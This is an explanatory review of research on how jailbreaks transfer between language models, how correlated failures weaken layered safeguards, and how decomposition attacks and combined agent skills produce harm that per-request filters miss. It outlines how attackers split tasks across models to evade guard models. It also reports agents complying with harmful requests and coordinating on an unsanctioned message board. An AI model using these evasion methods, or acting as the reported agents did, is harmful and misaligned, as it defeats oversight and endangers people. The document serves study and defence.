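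Attacks that optimised changes to a language model's internal representation of the prompt had almost no effect on independently developed models. The same kind of attack transferred consistently among 13 closely related versions of one Llama 3 model, made by training it further on three different datasets. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point the same way, was above 0.9 for pairs of these versions and below 0.05 for pairs of independent models. On another measure, CKA, some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. CKA ignores rotations, so it would give a perfect score to two networks that differ only by a rotation, even though the derivation predicts that attacks would fail to transfer between them. Cosine similarity therefore seems more relevant for attacks on representations.

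Researchers tested text attacks on 16 vision-language models, building each attack on two models and trying it on the other 14. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same underlying language model, while a shared image component made little difference. The derivation cannot predict this spread, because it implies only that attacks on the input can transfer between networks that compute similar functions.

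In these vision-language models, an adapter converts the image component's output into a form the language model can use, and the adapters differ between models. Altering an image therefore has much the same effect as altering the language model's representation directly, which would explain the failures reported in 2024. Gupta and colleagues found that image perturbations did transfer when they applied them after the adapter. They did not test models that process images and text together from the start.

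### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for measurements that predict transfer. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from three families and collected ten responses to each prompt. An AI judge scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score, and counted the prompt as a success if any response scored at least 0.5.

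They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest representations in each model and compared the two lists. If the lists share 50 prompts for every prompt tested, they contain 150 different prompts between them, and the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. The measure ignores rotations, so the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' argument would count as identical if $Q$ were a rotation. That is appropriate here because the jailbreaks changed the input.

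For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then compared prompts that succeeded on the target with prompts that failed on it, and calculated the probability that a successful prompt had been stronger on the source than a failed one. This probability was high for every pair of very similar models. It varied widely for dissimilar pairs, so similarity appears to be sufficient for predictable transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Making one model's representations more like another's also increased transfer, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

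This probability can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. A target could resist 99 prompts in 100 and still fail on the ones that were strongest on the source. Angell and colleagues also averaged the results for the two directions of transfer, which hides any difference between them.

Adversarial inputs can transfer between two models much better in one direction than in the other. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied short nonsensical strings that an attacker adds to a request. Strings built on Qwen 2.5 rarely worked on Llama 3.2, but transfer in the other direction was more successful. Llama 3.2 was also the harder model to jailbreak. An attack that overcomes stronger safety training may also overcome weaker training, though one pair of small models is weak evidence for a general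 rule.

Ball and colleagues also examined what a successful string does inside a model. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's representation that separates harmful from harmless requests and strongly influences whether the model refuses. Ball's team tested 990,000 combinations of request and string on each of four models. The further a string moved the representation away from refusal, the more likely it was to work on requests other than the one used to build it. Similarity in meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation.

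If an adversarial input made for one model fails to fool another, that is weak evidence that the second model is robust. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that success depended heavily on which source and target models were paired. One attack transferred best between detectors with the same architecture, while another depended more on shared training data. Testers who reuse inputs that fooled one model may therefore get a low success rate on another because they chose a poorly matched source.

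### What shared failures cost a layered defence

Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers that they can audit and upgrade independently. How much this helps depends on how often the safeguards fail on the same request. Two filters that each miss 1 harmful request in 100 would both miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 200 if the second missed half of what the first misses.

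For any two safeguards with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. In the 1-in-200 case, $\rho$ is about 0.49. But even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the figure for independent filters. Good filters are the most sensitive to this. If two poor filters each miss half of all requests, the same correlation raises their joint miss rate only from 25% to 27.5%.

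Filters with different designs and training can still miss the same requests, because some requests are hard for both to recognise. Suppose 2% of harmful requests are hard, and each filter misses a random half of those and none of the others. Each filter then misses 1% of harmful requests. Both miss a quarter of the hard ones, which is 0.5% of harmful requests, or 1 in 200 again.

### Programs written separately

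Engineers had already met this problem in ordinary software. One way to make a critical program more reliable was to have several teams write it separately and take a majority vote on the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more tests.

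The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of them too, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the pair had failed independently.

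Some of the shared failures came from common misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. However, a shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times.

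The experiment covered one small application. Knight and Leveson counted every test that several programs failed, including tests where the programs may have given different wrong answers, which a vote could have exposed. They concluded that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that the method is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment involved. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

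### Combined defences and alignment techniques

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences of an image classifier produces a strong one. They found that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and its defences could defeat the combinations by distorting the image only slightly more than was needed to defeat the strongest component alone. They suggest transfer as one reason, since some adversarial images worked against several defences. The classifiers were small, and an attacker with this much knowledge is close to a worst case.

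Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to techniques for preventing AI systems from causing harm. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failure and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, which is much safer than a single technique with a 1% chance of failure. But if the ten always fail together, the chance that all fail is 10%, and the single technique is ten times safer.

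Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. One condition is that AI systems learn early in training to pretend to share human goals. Three relatively cheap techniques share five of these conditions. Two of them train a model on ratings of its outputs, from people in one case and from an AI in the other. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found that debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations, complement each other better. According to their table, the only condition that might make both fail is that a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways.

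Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than measurement. Their table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, in the table they rate iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Two techniques with the same weakness may also fail in different cases, as the cosine mistake showed. The analysis is a good reason to measure joint failures, but it cannot show how common they are.

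### What partly independent layers still add

Layers that are only partly independent still reduce risk. In the 1-in-200 example, the second filter stops half of the requests that get past the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the reduction from adding a second safeguard as

$$p_1\big[1-P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})\big].$$

This is positive whenever the second safeguard catches anything that the first misses. Correlation makes the gain smaller, but only complete overlap eliminates it.

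Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the gain from layering safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set included 560 actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and return a verdict.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
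|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges closely match the hypothetical filters, since the second misses about half of what the first misses. The rules stop almost nine tenths of what the judge misses, even though they are less accurate than a second judge. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

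$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{both miss})}{\ln\sqrt{p_1p_2}},$$

which is 2 for two fully independent layers. It comes to 1.32 for the pair of judges and 2.06 for the rules with a judge. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the other layers. Yang tried an extra set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Developers who choose safeguards by their individual scores could easily add one that catches nothing new.

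Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there was too little data to establish it. The rules missed 53% of actions in a test set from areas they were not written for. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses. The experiment also did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

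Alotaibi and Ahmed tested adaptive attackers against seven safeguards around an older language model, Vicuna-7B. Five of the seven made no measurable difference to the attack success rate. A separate guard model cut it from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a second type of attack. Most of the correlation among the safeguards other than the guard model came from the difficulty of the requests. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of that correlation.

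They also warn against estimating a stack's protection from separate attacks on each safeguard. An attacker might get a request past one safeguard with one wording and past another with a different wording, even though neither wording would get past both. The formula for joint misses needs results on identical inputs. Even results on identical inputs do not give the success rate of an attacker who targets the whole stack, because some layers change what later layers receive. In their experiment, estimates built from the individual safeguards understated how often attacks got through the whole stack wherever the data allowed a comparison.

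Extra layers also add false alarms, because any one of them can block a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from the individual safeguards that the full stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%. A layer that catches little that the others miss can therefore make a system less useful without making it much safer.

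## How can a series of harmless requests add up to harm?

A set of safeguards can allow harm even when each one works correctly. Suppose a company's chatbot may report a team's total salary bill but not any one person's salary. The total is £400,000 in March and £452,000 in April, and the only change is that one person joined. Anyone who sees both totals can work out that the new colleague earns £52,000. A filter that checks each answer separately for individual salaries will correctly find none, and adding a second filter of the same kind won't prevent the disclosure.

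When somebody does this deliberately, researchers call it a decomposition attack. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it as splitting a harmful goal $h$ into requests $q_1,\dots,q_k$ that achieve it together but not individually. If $\models$ means "is enough to achieve", then

$$\{q_1,\dots,q_k\}\models h,\qquad \{q_i\}\not\models h\ \text{ for every } i.$$

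This is the conjunction that Spera described, with answers in place of capabilities.

A more accurate filter would not help. A finance manager planning a budget may ask for the April total in the same words as a nosy colleague. The two differ in what else they have learned and what they will do with it, but the request shows neither, so a check based only on the request cannot tell them apart. If one in 1,000 people who ask is snooping, a check that blocks the question refuses 999 legitimate users for each snooper. Blocking a random 1% of such requests would interrupt only about 6% of attacks that need six answers ($1-0.99^6$), and the attacker could ask again.

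### Two models that each seem safe

An attacker can spread requests across several models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied pairs in which one model is capable but refuses harmful work, while the other is less capable but seldom refuses. A developer who tests them separately might judge both safe, because the first refuses harmful tasks and the second fails at them. But many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult, harmless part and an easy, harmful part. The attacker can use the capable model for the difficult part and the weaker one for the rest. The attacker never has to defeat the capable model's safety training, because that model's part of the task is harmless.

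The four kinds of task were writing code with a deliberate security flaw, writing hacking scripts, making explicit images, and writing tweets to lower particular users' opinions of a politician. The capable models were three versions of Claude 3 and the image generator DALL-E 3, and the weaker models were open models. The table gives some of the success rates. For a model working alone, it gives the better of its results on the whole task and the divided task, except for DALL-E 3, which attempted only whole tasks.

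| Task | Weaker model alone | Capable model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B: 3.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B: 24.3% | Claude 3 Opus: 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B: 10.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5: 2.0% | DALL-E 3: 0% | 30.0% |

Splitting a task without adding a second model usually helped little, so most of the gain came from combining models. The pair with Llama 2 70B fits the description of two safe models well. Mistral 7B, however, wrote flawed code in a quarter of trials on its own, so pairing it with another model doubled an existing risk.

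Jones and colleagues expect this kind of misuse to grow as both the weaker and stronger models improve. Their results on flawed code support this better for the weaker model. When the stronger model was Claude 3 Opus, replacing the 13B version of Llama 2 with the 70B version raised the success rate from 4.0% to 42.7%. When the weaker model was Llama 2 70B, replacing Claude 3 Haiku with the more capable Opus raised the rate only from 39.0% to 42.7%, which is close to the margin of error. Larger models did not always do better, since Mixtral 8x7B did worse in combination than Mistral 7B, a smaller model from the same family.

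GPT-4 judged whether the code and scripts worked. It also simulated the readers of the tweets, so the tweet experiment is weak evidence about real people. The researchers did not try hard to jailbreak the capable models, and they acknowledge that a better jailbreak might have outperformed the combination on some tasks.

### How much a set of answers gives away

A count of successes gives no credit for answers that bring an attacker only part of the way. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, measure partial progress as well. Let $p_0$ be the attacker's degree of belief in the right answer to a forbidden question before the conversation, and $p_1$ the degree of belief after reading all the replies. The leakage is

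$$p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

The logarithm measures how much the belief rose, and the factor $p_1$ gives more weight to attackers who end up confident. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The total can be large even if no reply contains anything forbidden.

Glukhov and colleagues used 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters had flagged. For each one, a small model asked a larger, filtered model up to six questions and then answered the original question. On average, this method leaked more information than a standard automated jailbreak and triggered the filters less often. The flagged questions are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge, since experts did not consider them explicitly dangerous. Some could not be usefully divided because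 they asked for a single fact.

A provider could try to keep the expected leakage of each reply below a small limit $\epsilon$, for example by randomising some replies. For $k$ replies in separate conversations, Theorem 5.3 gives

$$\text{expected total leakage}\le k\epsilon+\sum_{j=2}^{k}D_j,$$

where $D_j$ measures how strongly the $j$th exchange depends on the earlier ones, given what the attacker believed at the start. If there is no such dependence, the total is at most $k\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, 20 replies could leak up to 2.0, about as much as the rise from 10% to 90%. This is a ceiling, and an attacker may not reach it. In the salary example, the dependence matters most. Either total alone says almost nothing about the new colleague's pay, but April's total is March's plus the salary, so the pair reveals it exactly.

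To keep the total below 0.1 over 20 independent replies, the provider would have to limit each reply to 0.005. Glukhov and colleagues also measure the benefit to ordinary users as information gained, and Theorem 5.4 shows that the limit restricts the benefit of each reply to at most $\epsilon$ plus two other terms. One term is large when forbidden knowledge would not answer the user's question, and the other is large when the reply makes an attacker more confident of a permitted answer. The limit therefore need not reduce the benefit much for someone asking about an unrelated subject, but a vaccine researcher whose questions overlap almost completely with forbidden ones might learn barely more than 0.005 from each reply.

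Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Removing names from datasets failed to protect people because others could combine the remaining details to identify them. Differential privacy, which adds controlled noise, was a response to that problem.

### Agents given whole and divided tasks

Agents can both explain the steps of a harmful task and carry them out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, messaging and file storage. Nearly half involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. A program divided the tasks into an average of six subtasks each. The researchers showed each subtask by itself to three guard models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guard models labeled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks benign,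 and a human check of 150 subtasks agreed with at least 94% of each model's labels.

If such a filter flags 3% of subtasks independently, it flags at least one of the six in about 17% of tasks, so letting 97% of subtasks through doesn't mean letting 97% of attacks through. "Benign" also means only that a subtask looked harmless without its context.

Seven agents received each task whole and then in parts, with no memory of earlier parts. The group of six in the table includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

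| Result | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | 2.8% at most | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The refusal rates for divided tasks are low even though Kothamasu and colleagues counted a task as refused if the agent declined any part of it. Most divided attacks that failed did so because the agent made a mistake while carrying out the task.

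Dividing the tasks probably made them easier to complete as well as harder to recognise as harmful, so fewer refusals may not explain the whole rise in completed tasks. The researchers also tested a weak model whose safety training had been removed. It refused none of the undivided tasks but completed none, which suggests that an attacker needs a more capable agent. But the researchers did not test this model on the divided tasks. It might have completed some of the parts, and an attacker would not have needed an agent with safeguards for those.

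### Was the help available anyway?

A model adds little to an attack if the attacker could have found every harmless piece with a search engine, however often the attack succeeds. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a real case in which people apparently linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups used ChatGPT to develop malware. The models refused direct requests for malicious content but supplied components that were not malicious in themselves. OpenAI found no evidence that this gave these users any capability they could not have got from public sources.

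Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that most existing safety tests can't show whether splitting a harmful task into harmless requests helps an attacker, because web searches or open models are enough to solve the tests. The researchers measure uplift, the attacker's success rate with the guarded model minus the success rate of a weak model alone. They selected 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong, guarded models refused, and strong models without such safeguards could answer. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of these questions when asked directly, but an attacker who divided them into smaller requests got 45.3% right.

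The uplift is smaller than the gap between those two figures. The 1.3% is low because GPT-5 refused most of the questions. The proper baseline is the weak model, which scored close to random guessing. Only about 1% of the 4,800 candidate questions passed every stage of selection, so the experiment shows that divided requests can provide real uplift, but not how often they do. Harmless answers can also provide uplift after the conversation ends, as training data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that training an open model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

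### Checking the whole sequence

In the salary example, a check that keeps a record of the March question can block the April one. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on complete agent conversations. The better monitors had about a 95% chance of rating a harmful sequence as more suspicious than a harmless one, but they were poor at raising an alarm at the right moment.

A provider cannot monitor what a user sends to another provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Even within one service, two colleagues could each ask for one of the salary totals and then compare them. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) that a provider's records can be identical whether or not separate users combine their answers elsewhere.

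### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which may look like any other message that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to follow a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. A model that had to avoid writing phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails.

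They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, belong outside the model. They also think misuse is easier to identify afterwards than to prevent request by request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and at any attack that followed. A case from the following year gives this some support. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations even though the attackers had split their work into small, seemingly innocent tasks.

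Narayanan and Kapoor still see uses for model testing. They make an exception to their argument for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. They want red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, to give early warning of what attackers could do. They also prefer that outsiders lead it, since a developer has little incentive to discover a danger it cannot fix.

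Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use. There is good evidence for this. If a model completes a harmful task on request, an attacker doesn't need to split the task up, so a failed test is informative even though a passed one doesn't rule out harm from combined requests. Refusals can also obstruct an attacker who does split the task up. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered a far larger share of sub-questions than of questions asked directly, but still only 48.3%.

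Capability tests also matter because the value of harmless help depends on what the model knows and can do, which a developer can measure before release. These tests are especially important when the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then run the model without a provider's monitoring and may be able to remove its refusal training. Testing before release may then be the developer's last chance to withhold a dangerous capability.

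Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models too, and repeating the tests as new models are released. If 20 models are already available, one release creates 20 new pairs, so an old model can become more dangerous without changing.

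## When do safe tools, skills and agents make an unsafe system?

A person who splits a harmful task into harmless requests carries each answer over to the next request. An agent with several tools, or a group of agents that exchange messages, can pass results from one step to the next without that person, so harm can arise without an attacker or a plan. Computer security researchers encountered this problem decades ago, when armed forces wanted computers that could hold both secret and public data without leaking the secrets.

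### Secure systems that leak after somebody connects them

Noninterference is the security requirement that nothing people do with secret data on a computer affects what users without clearance can see. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems can each meet this requirement separately but violate it when connected.

The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* gives a small example. An encryption device receives two secret bits, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and generates a random bit $R$. It sends $R$ to a secret output and sends

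$$L=H_1\oplus H_2\oplus R$$

to a public one, where $\oplus$ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. $R$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $L$ is too, whatever the secrets are, and a public reader learns nothing. Now suppose an engineer runs a wire from the secret output back to the second secret input. The wire joins one secret connection to another, so it seems harmless. But $H_2$ now equals $R$, and

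$$L=H_1\oplus R\oplus R=H_1,$$

so the device publishes the first secret, although every part of it still works as designed.

Leaks like this can be hard to find by testing. Suppose a machine shows the public a random digit each day, and a faulty copy shows that day's secret digit instead. If the secret is 7, the faulty machine shows 7, but the sound machine might have too. Every run of the faulty machine is a possible run of the sound one, so a tester who judges runs one at a time will never find a violation. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) makes the general point that such requirements apply to the whole set of possible runs, not to any single run.

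Approval rules can fail in the same way. *Multilevel Security* describes an American rating scheme under which a computer rated B3 could generally handle unclassified to secret data, or confidential to top secret data, but no computer could handle both unclassified and top secret data. An engineer could link two B3 computers at the secret level, one holding unclassified and secret data and the other holding secret and top secret data. Each computer obeyed the rule, but together they handled the range of data that the rule prohibited on any single computer.

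### What Spera proved about agents

Spera proves a similar result for agents using the smallest conjunction, in which $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give the forbidden $f$ but neither does alone. For example, if one agent can read customer records ($u_1$) and another can send messages outside the company ($u_2$), together they can leak the records ($f$).

If $\mathcal R$ is the collection of all safe sets, then

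$$\{u_1\}\in\mathcal R,\qquad \{u_2\}\in\mathcal R,\qquad \{u_1\}\cup\{u_2\}\notin\mathcal R.$$

This completes the proof, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that combining safe sets always gives a safe set.

The theorem shows that testing agents separately cannot provide a general guarantee that they will be safe together. It does not show that a particular pair is unsafe, or how often unsafe pairs occur. Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem goes further than the proof, which assumes that anything one agent can do becomes available to the whole group and stays available. That assumption does not hold for a system that controls what passes between its agents.

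Spera looked for rules with several requirements in real use. In 42.6% of 900 records of agents using several tools, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together. Many such steps are harmless, as in Spera's example of booking a trip, where the agent can issue an itinerary only after booking both the flight and the hotel. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common harmful combinations are.

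In this model, no capability can block a rule, so removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe. In a real system, though, removing a filter may make the system less safe. Some unsafe sets are minimal, meaning that they become safe if they lose any one capability. A group of agents is therefore unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. If a leak needs three capabilities and three agents hold one each, every agent and every pair passes testing, but the three together are unsafe.

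### How often skills have the ingredients for harm

Wang and colleagues measured how common risky pairs are in ClawHub, a public registry of agent skills. They downloaded 1,520 skills and used fixed text patterns to label each with any of their eight capabilities. On their own, 869 of the skills already had one of the ten forbidden combinations. The other 651 passed, and they form

$$\frac{651\times650}{2}=211{,}575$$

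pairs. In 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, the two skills together had a forbidden combination. The most common was file reading in one skill and network access in the other, which occurred in 72% of the flagged pairs.

The labels were crude because the text patterns could count a skill as having access to credentials even if its documentation said that users need no API keys. Wang and colleagues therefore audited a sample. One pair can match several forbidden combinations, so they counted each match separately and drew 20 matches for each of the ten combinations. Two language models judged all 200 matches, and a human who could see both verdicts made the final decision, upholding 39.

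The estimate for the whole registry gives more weight to the more common combinations. The combination of reading files and sending data out made up 43% of all matches, but only 2 of the 20 sampled were real risks. Of 20 sampled matches for a combination that could let a skill gain extra privileges, 9 were real risks, but this combination made up only 1.5% of all matches. After weighting, an estimated 18.2% of matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

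That figure is the share of matches that are real, not the share of pairs that are risky. Applied to all 78,878 matches, it gives about 14,400 real ones. Each risky pair has at least one real match, so at most about 14,400 pairs are risky, or 6.8% of the total. If the matches for any one pair are either all real or all false, an estimated 4.05% of pairs are risky. At that rate, a user who picked ten of the 651 skills at random would have 45 pairs, of which 1.8 would be risky on average.

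These estimates depend heavily on the two language models. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 matches, and the human upheld every one of those verdicts, so human judgement decided only the other 41. A mistake that both models made could easily have gone uncorrected, especially as the human saw their answers first. Wang and colleagues recommend a second auditor and a blind review.

More than half of the skills in this registry had a forbidden combination on their own, so a user who installs skills without screening may be at risk after installing just one.

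### Did the combination cause the harm?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on one risky combination, the ability to download a program and run it. They gave models the text of two skills that together provided these capabilities and asked outright for the harmful action. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for it in all 39 trials, though in three of them it issued only the download command. In a stricter repeat with nine trials per model, Haiku issued both commands every time, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

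To test whether the skills mattered, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills. They ran this control three times on each of six models from other companies.

| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| First skill of the risky pair | 12 of 18 |
| Second skill of the risky pair | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
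| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills because the request already contained the whole harmful idea. The models in this control had no working tools, so they could comply just by writing a response, which required no skills. The control does not explain why adding skills lowered compliance, but the cause was probably the extra text rather than the capabilities it described, since the unrelated pair lowered compliance about as much as the risky pair.

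In the example of Bob and the bank account, the system was safe with neither update and with each one alone, so only the combination could explain the failure. Here the case with neither skill was the worst of all. The experiment therefore measures how willing models are to carry out a harmful request, and provides no evidence that the combination caused harm. It also shows a weakness of the four-term contrast that isolated the fault in Bob's case. For the risky pair the contrast is

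$$\frac{11-12-11+17}{18}=\frac{5}{18},$$

which is positive even though installing the pair made the models more likely to refuse. The contrast identifies a compositional failure only if the first three cases are safe.

The control does not affect the count of risky pairs, which did not depend on the models' behavior. It also does not explain the Haiku result, since Haiku was not among the six models. Another set of trials used abstract descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills. When the harmful instruction came from injected text rather than the user, no model issued a forbidden command in 27 attempts.

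### Three ways one skill can mislead the next

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with and without the combination. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, simulates files, services and approval systems. It counts a trial as harmful only if the agent takes a harmful step in the simulation, such as installing a harmful skill or approving a risky request, rather than just describing one.

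They studied three mechanisms. In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, one might find a file and the other might change who can open it. In misplaced trust, a skill that reviews software reports that a harmful skill is safe, and the agent installs it. In confused authorisation, the agent treats advice from an earlier skill as permission. The table gives the average rate of harm across the models tested for each mechanism, but the models were not the same for all three.

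| Mechanism | Condition | Harmful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Capability flow (nine models) | Finding skill only | 0% |
| | Acting skill only | 1.4% |
| | Both skills | 33.6% |
| Misplaced trust (five models) | No endorsement | 1.1% |
| | Endorsement from an earlier skill | 83.9% |
| Confused authorisation (ten models) | Unrelated context | 15.7% |
| | Related context, no earlier skill | 27.0% |
| | Strong assessment from an earlier skill | 34.0% |

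For capability flow, the low rates with one skill are partly a result of the scoring. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent acts on the same target that the finding skill discovered, so the finding skill alone can never produce a harmful trial. The result with both skills is still informative, because the task was written in ordinary language and did not tell the agent to link them. DeepSeek-V4 linked them in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Claude Opus 4.6 caused harm in 1.3% of trials with both skills, slightly less than its 1.7% with the acting skill alone. The same pair of skills can therefore be dangerous with one model and almost harmless with another, so a registry cannot certify the pair without naming the model.

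The average for misplaced trust also obscures a large difference between models. With an endorsement, four of the five models installed the harmful skill in 96.5% to 100% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2%. It is debatable whether the reviewing skill was safe on its own. A reviewing skill that endorses harmful software fails at its main task, and testing it on harmful examples might have revealed this before anyone combined it with an installer.

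The evidence for confused authorisation is weaker. Approvals of risky requests rose by 18.3 percentage points from the first condition to the last, but 11.3 points came from related context without any earlier skill, and the strong assessment added only about 7. The 71.8% increase in the paper's abstract is between the two conditions with no earlier skill, so it does not measure the effect of combining skills.

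Approval rates depended more on what an earlier skill reported than on whether there was one. In 52 of the cases, Xie and colleagues also tried an earlier skill that reported plain findings. Models then approved 18.4% of risky requests, compared with 35.1% when they had related context but no earlier skill, and 39.6% when the earlier skill gave an assessment that sounded like approval.

### Groups of agents

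An agent with several skills usually has all their capabilities in one session. Separate agents combine their capabilities only if output passes between them, so the risk depends on which agents can communicate and, as the study of interaction topology found, in what order. Jones and colleagues tested a simple case, in which one person passed output between two models.

Developers may try to prevent unwanted combinations by running agents separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that still coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Its co-author Greenblatt (2026) notes that they ran in separate sandboxes.

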